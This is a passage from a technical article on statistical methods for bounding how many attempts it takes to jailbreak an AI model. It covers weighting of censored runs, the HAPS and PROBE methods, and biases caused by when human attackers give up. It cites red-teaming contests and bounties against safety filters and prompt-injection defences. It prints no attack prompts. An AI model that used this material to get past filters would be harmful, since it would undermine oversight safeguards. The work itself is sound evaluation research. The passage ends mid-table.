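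Suppose a program reviews a particular run three times, continuing it with probability 0.2 after attempt 10, 1 after attempt 20 and 0.5 after attempt 30. If the model fails at attempt 24, the weight is 1/0.2 = 5. If it fails at attempt 34, the weight is 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10. Frequent reviews can lead to large weights because the probabilities multiply. With a 90% chance of continuing after every attempt, a failure at attempt 51 has a weight of 194. A few well-spaced reviews keep the weights much smaller.

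The program should record the probability it used at each checkpoint so that the evaluator can compute the weights even after losing the score or classifier behind the decision. *MT-JailBench* recommends that multi-turn evaluations report and control their budgets. If the budget reacts to the run, a single number can't describe it, so the report should include the continuation rule.

Suppose that in the example the model failed in one wavering run at each attempt from 11 to 18, and in a flat-refusal run at attempt 19. The weighted share of failures is 8% before attempt 19 and at least 13% with it included. The 90% bound is therefore 19, the first attempt at which the share exceeds 10%. Without weights, the share first exceeds 10% at the sixth failure (6 in 52), which is at attempt 16, so the bound is 16.

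The unweighted bound is too low here, so it errs on the side of caution. This depends on flat refusals being a sign that the model will keep resisting. If ten refusals in a row usually led the attacking program to a better tactic, the stopped runs would have failed more often than the others had they continued, and the unweighted bound would be too high.

### Rules that always prune

Many programs use no random draw and stop every run with ten flat refusals. The 60 flat-refusal runs then have no chance of continuing, which violates positivity, and the evaluator sees only that 16 of the other 40 failed. The log is consistent with any failure rate by attempt 20 from 16%, if none of the 60 would have failed, to 76%, if all of them would have. Weighting can't narrow this range because there are no continued flat-refusal runs to weight. A failure-time model could predict how many of the 60 would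 have failed, but the evaluator couldn't use the log to check the prediction.

The log can still be used for bounds up to the point of pruning, since every run reached attempt 10. For longer bounds, the evaluator can count the pruned runs as failures, as the naive bound does, but here that gives an estimated error rate of 76%, which is too high to be useful. If the rule had pruned only 3 of the 100 runs, counting them as failures would add at most three percentage points to the estimate. Pruning a rare kind of run outright may be worth that increase.

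Leaving each run a small chance of continuing is safer. With a 5% chance, the evaluator would expect to continue only three of the 60 flat-refusal runs, each with a weight of 20. This restores positivity but makes the estimate noisy, because a single failure among the three raises the estimated rate by 20 percentage points.

### Choosing which runs to continue

Pruning can also waste money when the early signs are weak. If the evaluator makes an independent draw for each run, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

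(E[Y/G] − κ²) / n,

where Y is 1 if the run would fail before the candidate bound and κ is the overall failure rate. In the example, κ is 0.31 and E[Y/G] is 0.6 × 0.25/0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.91, so the standard deviation is 9.0 percentage points. Giving all 100 runs the same 52% chance of continuing would cost as much on average and bring the standard deviation down to 7.1 points. The pruning rule does worse because flat-refusal runs are far from hopeless and produce nearly half of all failures (15 of an estimated 31).

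If only 1% of flat-refusal runs went on to fail, the same rule would do better than equal chances, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points instead of 5.4. Looking at the run before deciding helps only if the early responses are informative.

The best probabilities for continuing runs come from the same kind of calculation as the square-root rule for fixed budgets. Let p be the predicted chance that a run will fail before the candidate bound, c the budget needed to continue it, and g the probability of continuing it. Minimising the sum of p/g for a given expected budget makes g proportional to √(p/c), up to a maximum of 1. If the predicted chance of failure is 25% for flat-refusal runs and 40% for the others, and c is the same for all runs, the evaluator should continue about 47% of the flat-refusal runs and 59% of the others. If the chances are 1% and 40%, the evaluator should continue one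 in five of the flat-refusal runs and all of the others, as in the example. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average because the weights use the probabilities that the evaluator actually applied.

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) proposes DAPRO, a dynamic budget method for multi-turn attacks. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* sets each cap from the prompt before the run begins, whereas DAPRO can allocate the budget during the conversation. DAPRO's coverage guarantee does not require conditional independence given X, and the method controls the coverage error through the mean weight.

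A few histories with very small chances of continuing raise the mean weight much less than the largest weight. Suppose 99% of 1,000 runs have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 100, and the model fails before the candidate bound in 10% of the runs in each group. The mean weight is about 2, and the standard deviation of the estimated error rate is 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee for fixed budgets depends on the largest weight, so its error term would be several hundred percentage points, which would make it vacuous.

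The mean weight still allows rare, large errors in the estimate. About ten of the 1,000 runs have the unlikely history, and each has a 1% chance of continuing and then a 10% chance of failing. Roughly one log in 100 records such a failure, which raises the estimate by ten percentage points. In the other 99, the estimate is about a tenth of a point too low.

### Updating the bound during a run

The recorded history can improve the prediction as well as the weights. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, developed a method for patients whose doctors want a new prediction at a later visit. Their History-Aware Prediction Sets, or HAPS, use everything recorded up to a decision time s and aim for

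P(T lies in the predicted set | T > s) ≥ 1 − α.

The red-team equivalent would be to compute a new bound after, say, ten attempts. A run with ten firm refusals could receive a higher bound than one in which the refusals had already weakened. Coverage would then refer only to the runs still unbroken at attempt 10.

Waiting for some history can make the bounds much more informative. In two benchmark simulations by Wang and colleagues, even the ideal 90% lower bounds, computed from the true distribution of T given the starting features, are close to zero. The starting features don't contain enough information for any calibration method to make those bounds informative.

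HAPS assumes history-conditional independence in continuous time, with a rate of stopping at each moment instead of a probability at each checkpoint. An evaluator who didn't record the continuation probabilities can estimate them by modeling how likely the runs still going were to be stopped in each interval between checkpoints, then multiplying the resulting survival probabilities.

HAPS calibrates on runs that passed the decision time and ended in failure. Wang and colleagues mainly construct intervals with both a lower and an upper end. For a lower bound L alone, their estimating equation becomes the condition

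Σ (1/G_i) × [1{T_i ≥ L(H_i)} − (1 − α)] ≥ 0,

where H_i is the history of run i up to the decision time. The evaluator tries a family of candidate bounds and chooses the highest that satisfies the condition. For a 90% bound, a run that lasted at least as long as its candidate bound adds 0.1 times its weight to the sum, and a run that failed too early subtracts 0.9 times its weight. Suppose the log contains six failed runs with a weight of 5 and 20 with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 50. The early failures can then have a total weight of at most 5. One run of the heavier kind uses up the whole allowance, as do five of the lighter kind.

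HAPS uses only failed runs, so it needs a strict positivity condition, under which every run must have at least some fixed chance, η, of continuing until the model fails, however late that is. A red-team protocol with a maximum length cannot satisfy this condition for a model that may last longer. If the evaluator needs only a lower bound, the estimate α̂(q) is more practical, because no run has to continue beyond q.

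The coverage guarantee for HAPS is asymptotic, and the possible shortfall has two parts. The first is the average error in the estimated stopping probabilities, multiplied by 1/η² and divided by the share of runs that reach the decision time. If all runs reach it and η is 0.2, the multiplier is 25, so an average error of one percentage point could lower coverage by 25 points. This part disappears when the evaluator has set the probabilities and knows them exactly. The second part comes from the limited size of the log. With 1,000 calibration runs and 90% confidence, it is at least 17 points, and how much more depends on a constant that the theorem does not specify.

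Wang and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated datasets of 1,000 people, in which stopping depended on measurements that changed over time and 32% to 54% of the times were censored. They checked coverage on 500 more people whose event times were all known. The target was 90% coverage at decision times 0, 3 and 6.

| Method | Coverage in the two main simulation designs |
|---|---|
| HAPS | close to 90% at all three times |
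| Starting features only | too high at times 3 and 6 in both designs |
| Starting features only, with the interval cut off at the decision time | too high at times 3 and 6 in both designs |
| Starting features only, calibrated on people still under observation | too low at all three times in one design |

The methods that used only starting features also had coverage gaps at time 0, when there was no history to use for prediction. Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to the weights, which could not account for the later measurements that influenced stopping. In further comparisons, using the history in the weights kept coverage near the target, and using it in the predictions shortened the intervals. HAPS and its two extensions had median intervals 5% to 23% shorter than those of the simpler methods at time 3, and 34% to 75% shorter at time 6.

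HAPS can still have too little coverage if the stopping model is wrong. One extension, HAPS-DR, merges the calibrated interval with the uncalibrated prediction interval. For a lower bound, this means reporting the smaller of the two bounds, as Sesia and Svetnik do. HAPS-DR was more robust in the simulations but often produced wider intervals than necessary. The other extension, HAPS-A, corrects the weighted equation with predictions of coverage, so that the errors of the two models multiply. Both extensions are doubly robust but assume history-conditional independence.

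### Continuing runs that a user has stopped

Someone other than the evaluator may stop a run first. PROBE, the online method of Maor Lotan and colleagues, covers the case where an employee gives an AI agent a task and abandons it after R interactions. The employee's reasons for stopping may be strongly related to how long the agent would have needed. The organisation can then continue the stopped run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot affect the employee's work. The organisation chooses the probability π of continuing, which may depend on R, the features and all earlier tasks.

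PROBE's U is an upper bound, so a miss is a task still unfinished after U interactions. The organisation continues a selected run until the agent succeeds or reaches U. The weight 1/π corrects for the organisation's random draw, which comes after the employee's decision, so the proof doesn't need R and T to be independent. It does require the continued run to proceed as it would have without the interruption. That is plausible for an agent working alone. When a human attacker gives up, someone else would have to take over, and the time to failure would then depend partly on that person's skill.

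After each task, PROBE computes an error signal, e. Let m be a model's estimate, made before the task begins, of the chance that the bound will be too low. If the organisation doesn't run the task as far as U, then e = m. If it does,

e = m + (Y − m)/π,

where Y is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. This is the same correction that made the earlier failure-rate estimates doubly robust. The method then updates a number a, which controls how cautious the next bound will be:

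new a = max(0, a + η(e − α)).

Here η is a step size. The next bound is the number of interactions that the agent is predicted to exceed with probability proportional to exp(−a), so increasing a raises the bound.

Suppose α = 0.1, π = 0.25 and m = 0.1. If the organisation skips the task, e is 0.1 and a does not change. If it runs the task and the agent succeeds in time, e is −0.3 and a falls by 0.4η. After a miss, e is 3.7 and a rises by 3.6η. If the true chance of a miss is 10%, e averages 0.1, as it should. With a bad estimate of m = 0.3, the three values of e are 0.3, −0.9 and 3.1, but e still averages 0.1.

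In one experiment, Maor Lotan and colleagues used logs of an agent trying to fix real software problems. The budget averaged 15 interactions per task. They ran each method on 1,000 tasks with a target coverage of 90%, and repeated this ten times.

| Method | Coverage | Average upper bound (interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without calibration | 81.7% | 80 |
| Inverse-censoring weights | 84.2% | 85 |
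| Inverse-censoring weights, with every skipped task counted as a miss | 97.4% | 258 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 |

Using weights alone worked poorly even though the weighted signal is correct on average. Maor Lotan and colleagues explain that each skipped task made the next bound slightly more optimistic, and that limits on the calibration setting kept the rare, heavily weighted misses from fully correcting this. Counting every skipped task as a miss raised coverage but gave an average bound more than twice PROBE's. PROBE's average bound varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 20 interactions. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the update rule and how much from PROBE's budget allocation.

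R was zero in all the experiments, meaning no employee had started the task before the organisation decided whether to run it. They therefore don't test PROBE on runs that people abandoned for reasons related to T, although the proof covers such runs.

Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest using the framework for unsafe behaviour as well. For a lower bound L on time to failure, a miss would be a failure before L, and the organisation would need to continue a stopped run only as far as L. Runs that users had already continued to L would need no extension.

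### One budget for a whole campaign

Red teams often have one budget for many runs, such as 1,000 attempts or a week of staff time. If the model lasts a long time in one run, less of the budget remains for the next. How this affects the assumptions depends on whether the runs share anything that the features don't capture.

If the times to failure are independent given the features X, the budget left over from earlier runs carries no information about when the next run will fail, so each run's budget is still independent of its time to failure given X. But the runs are no longer independent draws, because the stopping point of one depends on the time to failure of another. The standard proofs for fixed and adaptive cutoffs assume independent draws, so they don't apply directly.

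A hidden factor shared by several runs distorts the estimates more. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 campaigns of two runs each, with 20 attempts per campaign, and in half of them the provider has switched on a stricter filter without telling the evaluator. In each run, the model fails at attempt 5 without the filter and would fail at attempt 25 with it. Without the filter, the first run leaves 15 attempts for the second, but with it the first run uses all 20 and the second never starts. All the second runs in the log therefore come from campaigns without the filter and end in failure at attempt 5. Based on these runs, the estimated chance of failure within ten attempts is 100%, but the true chance is 50%.

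History-conditional independence still holds if the history includes the whole campaign, because the length of the first run determines how many attempts are left for the second. Positivity fails, however, because the second run has no chance of starting in a campaign with the filter. The evaluator can restore it by stopping the first run after attempt 10 with probability 1/2 and giving the remaining ten attempts to the second. The weight of a second run then has to account for this decision, which is made during the first run. The 50 campaigns without the filter provide 50 second runs with a weight of 1. The other 50 provide about 25 second runs with a weight of 2, none of which fails within ten attempts. The estimate is 50/100, or 50%, which is the correct value.

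Giving each run 10 attempts from the start would be simpler and would need no weights, but no bound could then exceed 10. The random rule still lets some first runs reach attempt 20.

The naive bound stays valid under a shared budget as long as the true times to failure of the planned runs and the next run are exchangeable. Shortening some runs can only lower the k-th smallest logged time, which makes the bound more cautious. The evaluator has to fix the number of planned runs in advance and log a time of zero for any that never start. Leaving those runs out could raise the bound, because the budget tends to run out when the model has lasted a long time in the earlier runs.

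PROBE does not require tasks to be independent or exchangeable, and it allows the chance of continuing a run to depend on everything that happened in earlier runs. The tradeoff is that its guarantee is an average over the stream and does not cover a new run after the campaign has ended.

PROBE also prevents one long run from using up the budget for the next. For each task, it deducts the expected number of interactions it allows and carries any unused allowance forward. If the organisation has a one-in-eight chance of continuing a run for up to 120 further interactions, PROBE deducts 15, whether or not the run continues and however soon the agent finishes. The actual number of interactions can therefore exceed the budget. For 1,000 tasks with an average budget of 15 interactions and a maximum of 300 per task, the theorem limits the overrun to about 4,800 interactions beyond the planned 15,000,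 with 90% confidence.

Some evaluators have a budget they cannot exceed. In the version of PROBE with a hard limit, the organisation allocates interactions to each task up to its bound, and stops when the remaining budget cannot cover the next task. The chance of continuing is then zero and the weight is undefined, so Maor Lotan and colleagues claim no coverage for the skipped tasks or for an average that ends when the budget runs out. Guaranteeing up to 300 interactions for each of the 1,000 tasks would require reserving 300,000 interactions, 20 times the average budget.

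## Attackers who stop at their own discretion

When a human attacker gives up on a run, her decision is not a random draw with a recorded probability of continuing. She may think the model is unbreakable, or may have found a target that pays better. If her reason is related to when the model would have failed, and the log does not capture that reason, weights based on the log cannot remove the resulting error.

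The bound is too low if attackers tend to abandon the runs in which the model would have lasted longest, because the remaining runs make the model look weaker than it is. The bound is too high if they tend to abandon runs in which the model would soon have failed. An evaluator who knows why attackers stopped can often predict the direction of the error, even if they can't correct it.

### Weak and strong targets

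Suppose half of the runs in a very large log face a weak target, which fails with probability 1% at each attempt, and half face a strong one, which fails with probability 0.1%. The targets might be two goals that the evaluator filed under the same type. The log does not distinguish them, so every run has the same features X. The time to failure is at least L with probability

P(T ≥ L) = ½ × 0.99^(L − 1) + ½ × 0.999^(L − 1).

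This is 90.4% for L = 20 and 89.9% for L = 21, so the true 90% bound is 20 attempts.

Each attacker examines the target before the first attempt and logs when she plans to stop. The planned stopping point is 100 attempts in 60% of the runs and 10 in the rest. The evaluator applies the fixed-cutoff method of Candès and colleagues with a cutoff of 100, which keeps only the runs with a planned stopping point of 100. All the weights are equal because X is the same for every run.

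If the plans were unrelated to the target, half of the retained runs would face weak targets and the method would give 20. But suppose the attackers can roughly tell how strong the target is and give up more often on strong ones, so that 90% of the weak-target runs and 30% of the strong-target runs persist. Three quarters of the retained runs then face weak targets. A retained run lasts to L with probability ¾ × 0.99^(L − 1) + ¼ × 0.999^(L − 1), which is 90.5% at L = 14 and 89.8% at L = 15, so the method gives 14. The model lasts that long in 93.2% of all runs, so the bound is safe but lower than necessary.

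With the shares reversed, 30% of the weak-target runs and 90% of the strong-target runs persist. Strong targets then make up three quarters of the retained runs, and the method gives a lower bound of 36. Only 83.5% of all runs last that long, so the evaluator would report a 90% bound that is too high for about one run in six.

The naive bound is 10 in both cases. It could not be higher under any pattern of failure times, because 40% of the runs stop at attempt 10. It covers 95.2% of runs and would remain valid however the attackers decided when to give up.

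Real attackers seldom say in advance when they will stop, so the log may show C only for abandoned runs. The evaluator might then read a bound off a Kaplan–Meier curve instead. The curve's first ten hazards come from all the runs and the later ones from the persistent attackers alone, so the errors are smaller but in the same direction.

| Method | Attackers give up on strong targets: bound (coverage) | Attackers give up on weak targets: bound (coverage) |
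|---|---|---|
| True 90% bound | 20 (90.4%) | 20 (90.4%) |
| Fixed cutoff at 100 | 14 (93.2%) | 36 (83.5%) |
| Kaplan–Meier curve | 17 (91.8%) | 28 (86.8%) |
| Naive bound | 10 (95.2%) | 10 (95.2%) |

### A formula for the error

The same reasoning works for any hidden cause. Take runs with one value of X, and read every probability below as applying to those runs. By the definition of conditional probability, the failure rate among retained runs is

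P(T < L | C ≥ c0) = P(T < L, C ≥ c0) / P(C ≥ c0).

Subtracting the true failure rate, P(T < L), gives

P(T < L | C ≥ c0) − P(T < L) = [P(T < L, C ≥ c0) − P(T < L) × P(C ≥ c0)] / P(C ≥ c0).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of the indicators 1{T < L} and 1{C ≥ c0}. So

**failure rate among retained runs − true failure rate = Cov(1{T < L}, 1{C ≥ c0}) / P(C ≥ c0).**

Under conditionally independent censoring, the covariance is zero. Otherwise, its sign determines whether coverage is too high or too low. Calibration sets L so that about α of the retained runs fail before it, so the true rate of failure before L is about α minus the gap. If the gap is positive, early failures are overrepresented among the retained runs, and coverage exceeds the target. If it is negative, the reverse holds and coverage falls short.

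The covariance is easy to work out when a hidden trait divides the runs into two equal groups and stopping is unrelated to T within each group. It is then a quarter of the difference in failure rates times the difference in persistence. At the bound of 36, 29.7% of the weak targets and 3.4% of the strong ones would have failed, so the covariance is

¼ × (0.297 − 0.034) × (0.3 − 0.9) = −0.039.

Dividing by 0.6, the share of runs retained, gives a gap of −6.6 percentage points. Up to rounding, this matches the difference between the failure rates among the retained runs (10.0%) and among all runs (16.5%). At the bound of 14, the same calculation gives a gap of +2.7 points.

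The two errors differ in size even though the attackers were equally selective in both cases. A higher bound covers more attempts, and the gap between the weak and strong targets' failure rates widens with more attempts, from 11 percentage points at 14 attempts to 26 at 36. In this example, the dangerous error therefore grows as it raises the bound, and the safe error shrinks as it lowers the bound.

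An attacker's trait can bias the bound only if it affects both how soon the model fails and how long the attacker persists. Attackers who give up at random don't bias it, however many there are, and neither does a tenfold difference in skill if skilled and unskilled attackers persist equally. A difference that large is plausible, since expert steering made universal jailbreaks about twelve times as common in the tests by Timm and colleagues.

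When the log contains several kinds of run, exact inverse-censoring weights restore the correct proportion of each kind. The overall gap is then the average of the gaps within each kind, so gaps with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose attackers give up on strong targets in biology runs and on weak ones in general runs, with the same numbers as before. Calibrating the two kinds together would give the correct bound of 20, while calibrating them separately would give 14 for one and 36 for the other. The method doesn't guarantee this cancellation, so an evaluator shouldn't count on it.

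Recording the trait solves the problem. If the log recorded whether each target was weak or strong, weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.3 would restore the even split. Collecting more runs without recording the trait would make the bound more precise, but it would still be wrong.

### Simulations that break independence on purpose

Bladt quantified both points in an October 2026 paper on insurance, *Conformal prediction regions for multivariate and censored lifetimes*. He applied the fixed-cutoff method to couples who share an annuity, aiming for a pair of lower bounds that both partners would outlive with 90% probability. Observation of each couple ended on a date when the insurer reviewed its contracts, which corresponds to the stopping point.

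Bladt took the ages and observation periods from 12,357 Canadian contracts and simulated the lifetimes, so the true coverage was known. Each setting had 300 datasets of 12,000 contracts, and the five-year cutoff kept 65% of the contracts. To break conditional independence, Bladt lowered or raised the death rates of couples observed for less than five years, whom the method drops.

| Death rates of the dropped couples | True coverage | Coverage estimated from retained couples |
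|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| 20% lower | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| 20% higher | 90.7% | 91.3% |

The true coverage moved in the direction the formula predicts, rising slightly when the dropped couples lived longer and falling slightly when they died sooner. It stayed above the 90% target in both cases. The effect was tiny because the dependence was mild. With about 9% of the retained couples missing their bounds, a 20% change in the failure rate of the other 35% would shift the total by roughly 0.35 × 0.2 × 9, or 0.6 points. The simulated shift was smaller, at 0.3 points.

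The last column is more worrying for anyone who hopes to catch the problem by testing the bound on held-out data. Bladt computed it as an evaluator would, from test contracts observed for at least five years. Those couples' death rates did not change, so the estimate cannot reflect what happened to the others. It moved in the wrong direction, though by less than the standard error of 0.8 points.

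A second set of simulations had a much stronger link between stopping and lifetime. Across its range, one feature raised the chance of being observed long enough from 17% to 92% and cut death rates by a factor of about seven. Stopping was independent of the lifetimes given this feature and the couple's ages. An analyst who used this feature and the ages to estimate the weights got coverage close to 90%, while one who used no features fell short at every sample size.

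| Contracts per dataset | Coverage without features (standard deviation) | Coverage with estimated weights (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.8% (2.9) | 90.6% (2.9) |
| 2,000 | 87.7% (1.4) | 90.2% (1.5) |
| 8,000 | 87.6% (0.8) | 90.1% (0.8) |

Using sixteen times as much data reduced the scatter but did not change the shortfall. This is the dangerous form of the weak-and-strong-target problem, because the contracts observed for a long time belonged disproportionately to people who would live longer.

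Bladt's method applies when observation ends on an administrative date, but not when a customer cancels, because the insurer cannot observe when someone who died would otherwise have cancelled. An attacker who gives up resembles the customer who cancels. The simulations therefore show how the error behaves when there is dependence, but not how strong that dependence is among attackers.

### Why attackers stop

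An evaluator can predict the sign of the error from a particular reason for stopping by asking whether the runs stopped for that reason would have failed sooner or later than other runs with the same features. The signs given below are derived from the covariance formula and some assumptions about people, not measured.

| Reason for stopping | Runs most likely to end early | Expected error in the bound | Confidence in the direction |
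|---|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | Strong targets, unskilled attackers | Too low | Fairly high, if attackers judge the target correctly |
| Boredom | Unclear | Too low if refusals are boring, too high if easy targets are | Low |
| Fixed deadline | Runs that began late | None if the starting date is unrelated to T | High under that condition, otherwise low |
| Pay per finding | Strong targets under flat pay | Too low, or too high if rare findings pay more | Low without the pay rules |
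| Account banned after near misses | Runs close to success | Too high | Fairly high, if near misses do predict success |
| Contest closed at the first success | Weak targets | Too high when targets are pooled | Fairly high |
| Skilled attackers leaving for better work | Skilled attackers' runs | Too high | Fairly high, if they leave before succeeding |

Some evidence from public contests suggests that attackers get discouraged. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests. The 464 participants could switch freely between 13 models whose names were hidden. They made about 12,000 attempts on the most robust model and 19,600 on the weakest, although most models had a similar number of attackers (130 to 160). This difference is consistent with people giving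 up sooner on the harder model. But the totals include attempts made after a first success, so some of the difference may come from attackers who kept exploiting a weak spot they had found.

When attackers quit because they are discouraged, the bound is safe only if they are right that further attempts were unlikely to succeed. If a model typically refuses ten times and gives way soon afterwards, people who leave after the tenth refusal abandon runs that were about to succeed, and the bound is too high. Boredom is even harder to classify, though someone who loses interest after an hour, whatever the model does, causes no error.

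Pay can encourage attackers to persist or to stop. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, credited each person with one success per model and target behaviour, and divided part of the prize money equally among successes. If there had been 3,000 successes in the first two weeks, for example, each would have earned $5 from that pool, however hard it had been. Flat pay gives people a reason to leave strong targets for weak ones. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, also gives them a reason to do so, because a high success rate improves an entrant's chance of ranking higher.

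Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest rewarded the opposite behaviour. Entrants attacked a simulated email assistant on 40 levels, and under the official rules each additional team that solved a level reduced everyone's score for it by 15%. A team that was alone in solving a level got 34,000 points, but only about 7,900 if nine more teams solved it. Entrants therefore had a strong incentive to persist on levels that no one else had solved, and a log that pooled the levels would contain long runs against strong targets and short ones against weak targets.

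Organisers know which model or level each attempt targeted. If they include it in X, they can correct for the share of attackers who persist on each, provided the target has no further hidden variation. Such variation can be large even within a narrow topic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) offered a bounty for getting past Anthropic's filters on ten questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four reports succeeded on the most resistant question and more than 30 on the easiest. An evaluator who recorded only "weapons" as the type of goal would have mixed weak and strong targets, much as in the example.

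Even a fixed deadline can bias the bound if attackers join at different times. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* contest, for instance, ran from 31 August to 29 September 2026 whatever the attackers achieved, but someone who joined on the last day had much less time than someone who joined on the first. If novices tend to join late, the long runs come mainly from experienced attackers and the bound is too low. If experts tend to join late, perhaps because the organiser has just added a prize, the bound is too high. Recording each attacker's starting date and experience would help correct much of this bias.

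Organisers can also move a contest's deadline. In Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), the organisers reserved the right to extend the contest if at least 10% of the levels had not been solved by at least four teams. An extension gives attackers more time against defences that have held up well. Everybody in a contest gets the same extra time, but if an evaluator pooled several contests with this rule, the longest runs would come from the toughest contests and the bound would be too high.

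Closing a contest at the first success has a similar effect, which can be severe. If ten people attack each of the weak and strong targets at the same pace until one of them succeeds, contests on weak targets close quickly, so the later hazards in the pooled log come almost entirely from strong ones. A bound from the Kaplan–Meier curve would be 38 attempts, with coverage of 82.7%. Analyzing each target separately removes this bias if the attackers' times to failure are independent within each target, because one person's success then carries no information about when another would have succeeded.

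Anthropic's public demonstration of its filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), came close to such a rule. Two days into the planned week, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Both prizes went to people who succeeded on the sixth or seventh day. The demonstration stayed open after someone won, but anyone still trying had less to gain. An entrant in one of Gray Swan's contests recalls in *Gray Swan AI* that prizes for the first success set off a race to break as many models as possible. In such a race, people may give up on a model because someone else has just broken it.

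Bans are a concern mainly for logs from ordinary use. Anthropic points out that a provider could watch for users who repeatedly set off its filters and investigate them. The effect of any bans on the bound depends on what triggers them. If the provider removes people who were getting close, the log loses the runs in which the model was about to fail, and the bound is too high. But a long string of blocked attempts may equally come from a clumsy attacker who was unlikely to succeed, and banning such attackers makes the bound too low. Contest rules also allow disqualification, for example when an entrant tries to identify a hidden model, but this has no obvious link to T.

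Early exits by skilled attackers are the most likely to mislead an evaluator who equates long runs with thorough testing. Suppose skilled attackers produce the runs with a 1% chance of failure per attempt, and only 30% of these attackers stay until attempt 100, compared with 90% of the rest. The arithmetic is the same as before, so the method gives 36 when the correct answer is 20.

The AISI contest offered its ten most successful entrants a fast track to job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. One entrant who tied for the most successes (924) now works as a red-team engineer at Gray Swan. A job offer after the closing date takes someone out of future contests but does not cut short their runs in this one. The weekly release of new targets, each with its own prizes, seems more likely to have drawn the best attackers away from unfinished runs.

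Several of these reasons usually apply at once. If discouraged novices and poached experts both leave the same bounty, the sign of the total error depends on how many of each leave and how long the model would have lasted against them. The naive bound is then the safe choice unless the evaluator can find out more.

### What bounties and contests record

Published results from bounties and contests contain detailed counts of attempts and successes. They say much less about the people who stopped without succeeding.

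Two other recent sources give figures for effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the AISI contest, which tested 22 models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a later bounty for Anthropic's filters.

| Programme | Pay | People | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty, first filters | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 in all | 405 invited, 183 active | About 4,720 hours |
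| Anthropic public demonstration | $55,000 to four people | 13,960 | More than 800,000 chats, over 10,000 hours |
| AISI agent contest | $171,800 prize pool | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts |
| Gray Swan indirect injection contest | $40,000 prize pool | 464 | 271,588 distinct attempts |
| Anthropic bounty, later filters | Maximum payouts of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign | Not stated with the results | About 198,000 attempts, 1,736 hours |

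The main results of these programmes do not give attackers' reasons for stopping or the length of each unfinished run. An evaluator would need at least the lengths for a survival analysis. Totals were enough for the organisers' aims, such as comparing models or collecting attacks.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent on the first bounty by dividing the usage logs into blocks of time and counting the blocks in which each person was active. They calibrated the result against a survey that paid $50 per response, regardless of the hours reported. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that relying on self-reported hours may make the estimate too high. If T is measured in hours, this uncertainty carries over to the bound. A paid survey of this kind could also ask people why they stopped.

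Sharma and colleagues counted participants as "active" if they had made at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times, which excluded 222 of the people they invited. That definition is reasonable for a headcount, but it would be a poor rule for choosing runs for a survival analysis. It would drop people who quit early and anyone who succeeded quickly with few blocks, so the remaining runs could make the filters look stronger than they were. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, which raises the same problem.

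Anthropic's demonstration filtered attackers in the opposite direction. Its headline figure of 339 attackers includes only people who passed at least one level. They averaged nearly 900 chats and 11 hours each, while the remaining 13,600 or so averaged roughly 37 chats and half an hour.

People without early success may well have become discouraged, but those numbers don't prove it. People who make 900 attempts will pass a level more often than people who make 37, even if everyone is equally skilled and stops at random. Totals are not enough to separate the two explanations. An evaluator would have to compare attackers who had made the same number of attempts, and check whether those who then stopped had been doing worse than those who continued.

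Times recorded only for successful attacks are just as easy to misread. In the later bounty, participants reported how long they had spent developing each attack they submitted. Only one submission exposed a vulnerability the organisers classed as high-risk, and it took 30 hours to develop. Total effort, including that of people who found nothing, was 1,736 hours. If the chance of success per hour had been constant and equal for everyone, the natural estimate of the average time to failure would be about 1,736 hours, almost 60 times the recorded time, though an estimate based on a single success is extremely uncertain. The paper's main measure, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries, includes the unsuccessful effort, but it counts a query by a novice who is about to quit the same as one by an expert in the thirtieth hour.

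In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, even some successes may be missing. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. If someone overlooked a success or didn't bother to submit it, the log would show the model as unbroken at that point, and the recorded time to failure would be too long. The paper also reports that a technical fault made one model temporarily unavailable. An outage like that is a nearly ideal reason for a run to stop, because it has no apparent connection with how close any attacker was to success.

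Contest platforms may already hold much of the missing data. If they store the time of each attempt with the user, model and goal, the organisers can reconstruct the unfinished runs and tell roughly who was still trying when the contest closed. Someone whose last attempt came ten minutes before the deadline was probably stopped by it, while someone who made no attempts in the final two weeks had probably quit. The log alone won't show whether that person was discouraged, bored or busy elsewhere, but organisers have regular opportunities to ask. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection contest several times in 2026, and a three-week public bounty on the same kind of attack has followed.

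## Checking whether stopping is exogenous enough

Stopping is *exogenous* if whatever ends a run is unrelated to when the model would have failed. An evaluator who draws the caps at random knows this holds. If attackers choose when to quit, the evaluator needs evidence that it holds, and can't get it from logged times and outcomes alone, however many runs there are.

### Two worlds with the same log

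Suppose 200 runs have the same features, and the model fails in 20 of them within ten attempts. The attackers then abandon 90 of the other 180 runs, and the model fails by attempt 20 in 18 of the 90 that continue. Two scenarios could produce these counts.

| Course of the run | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
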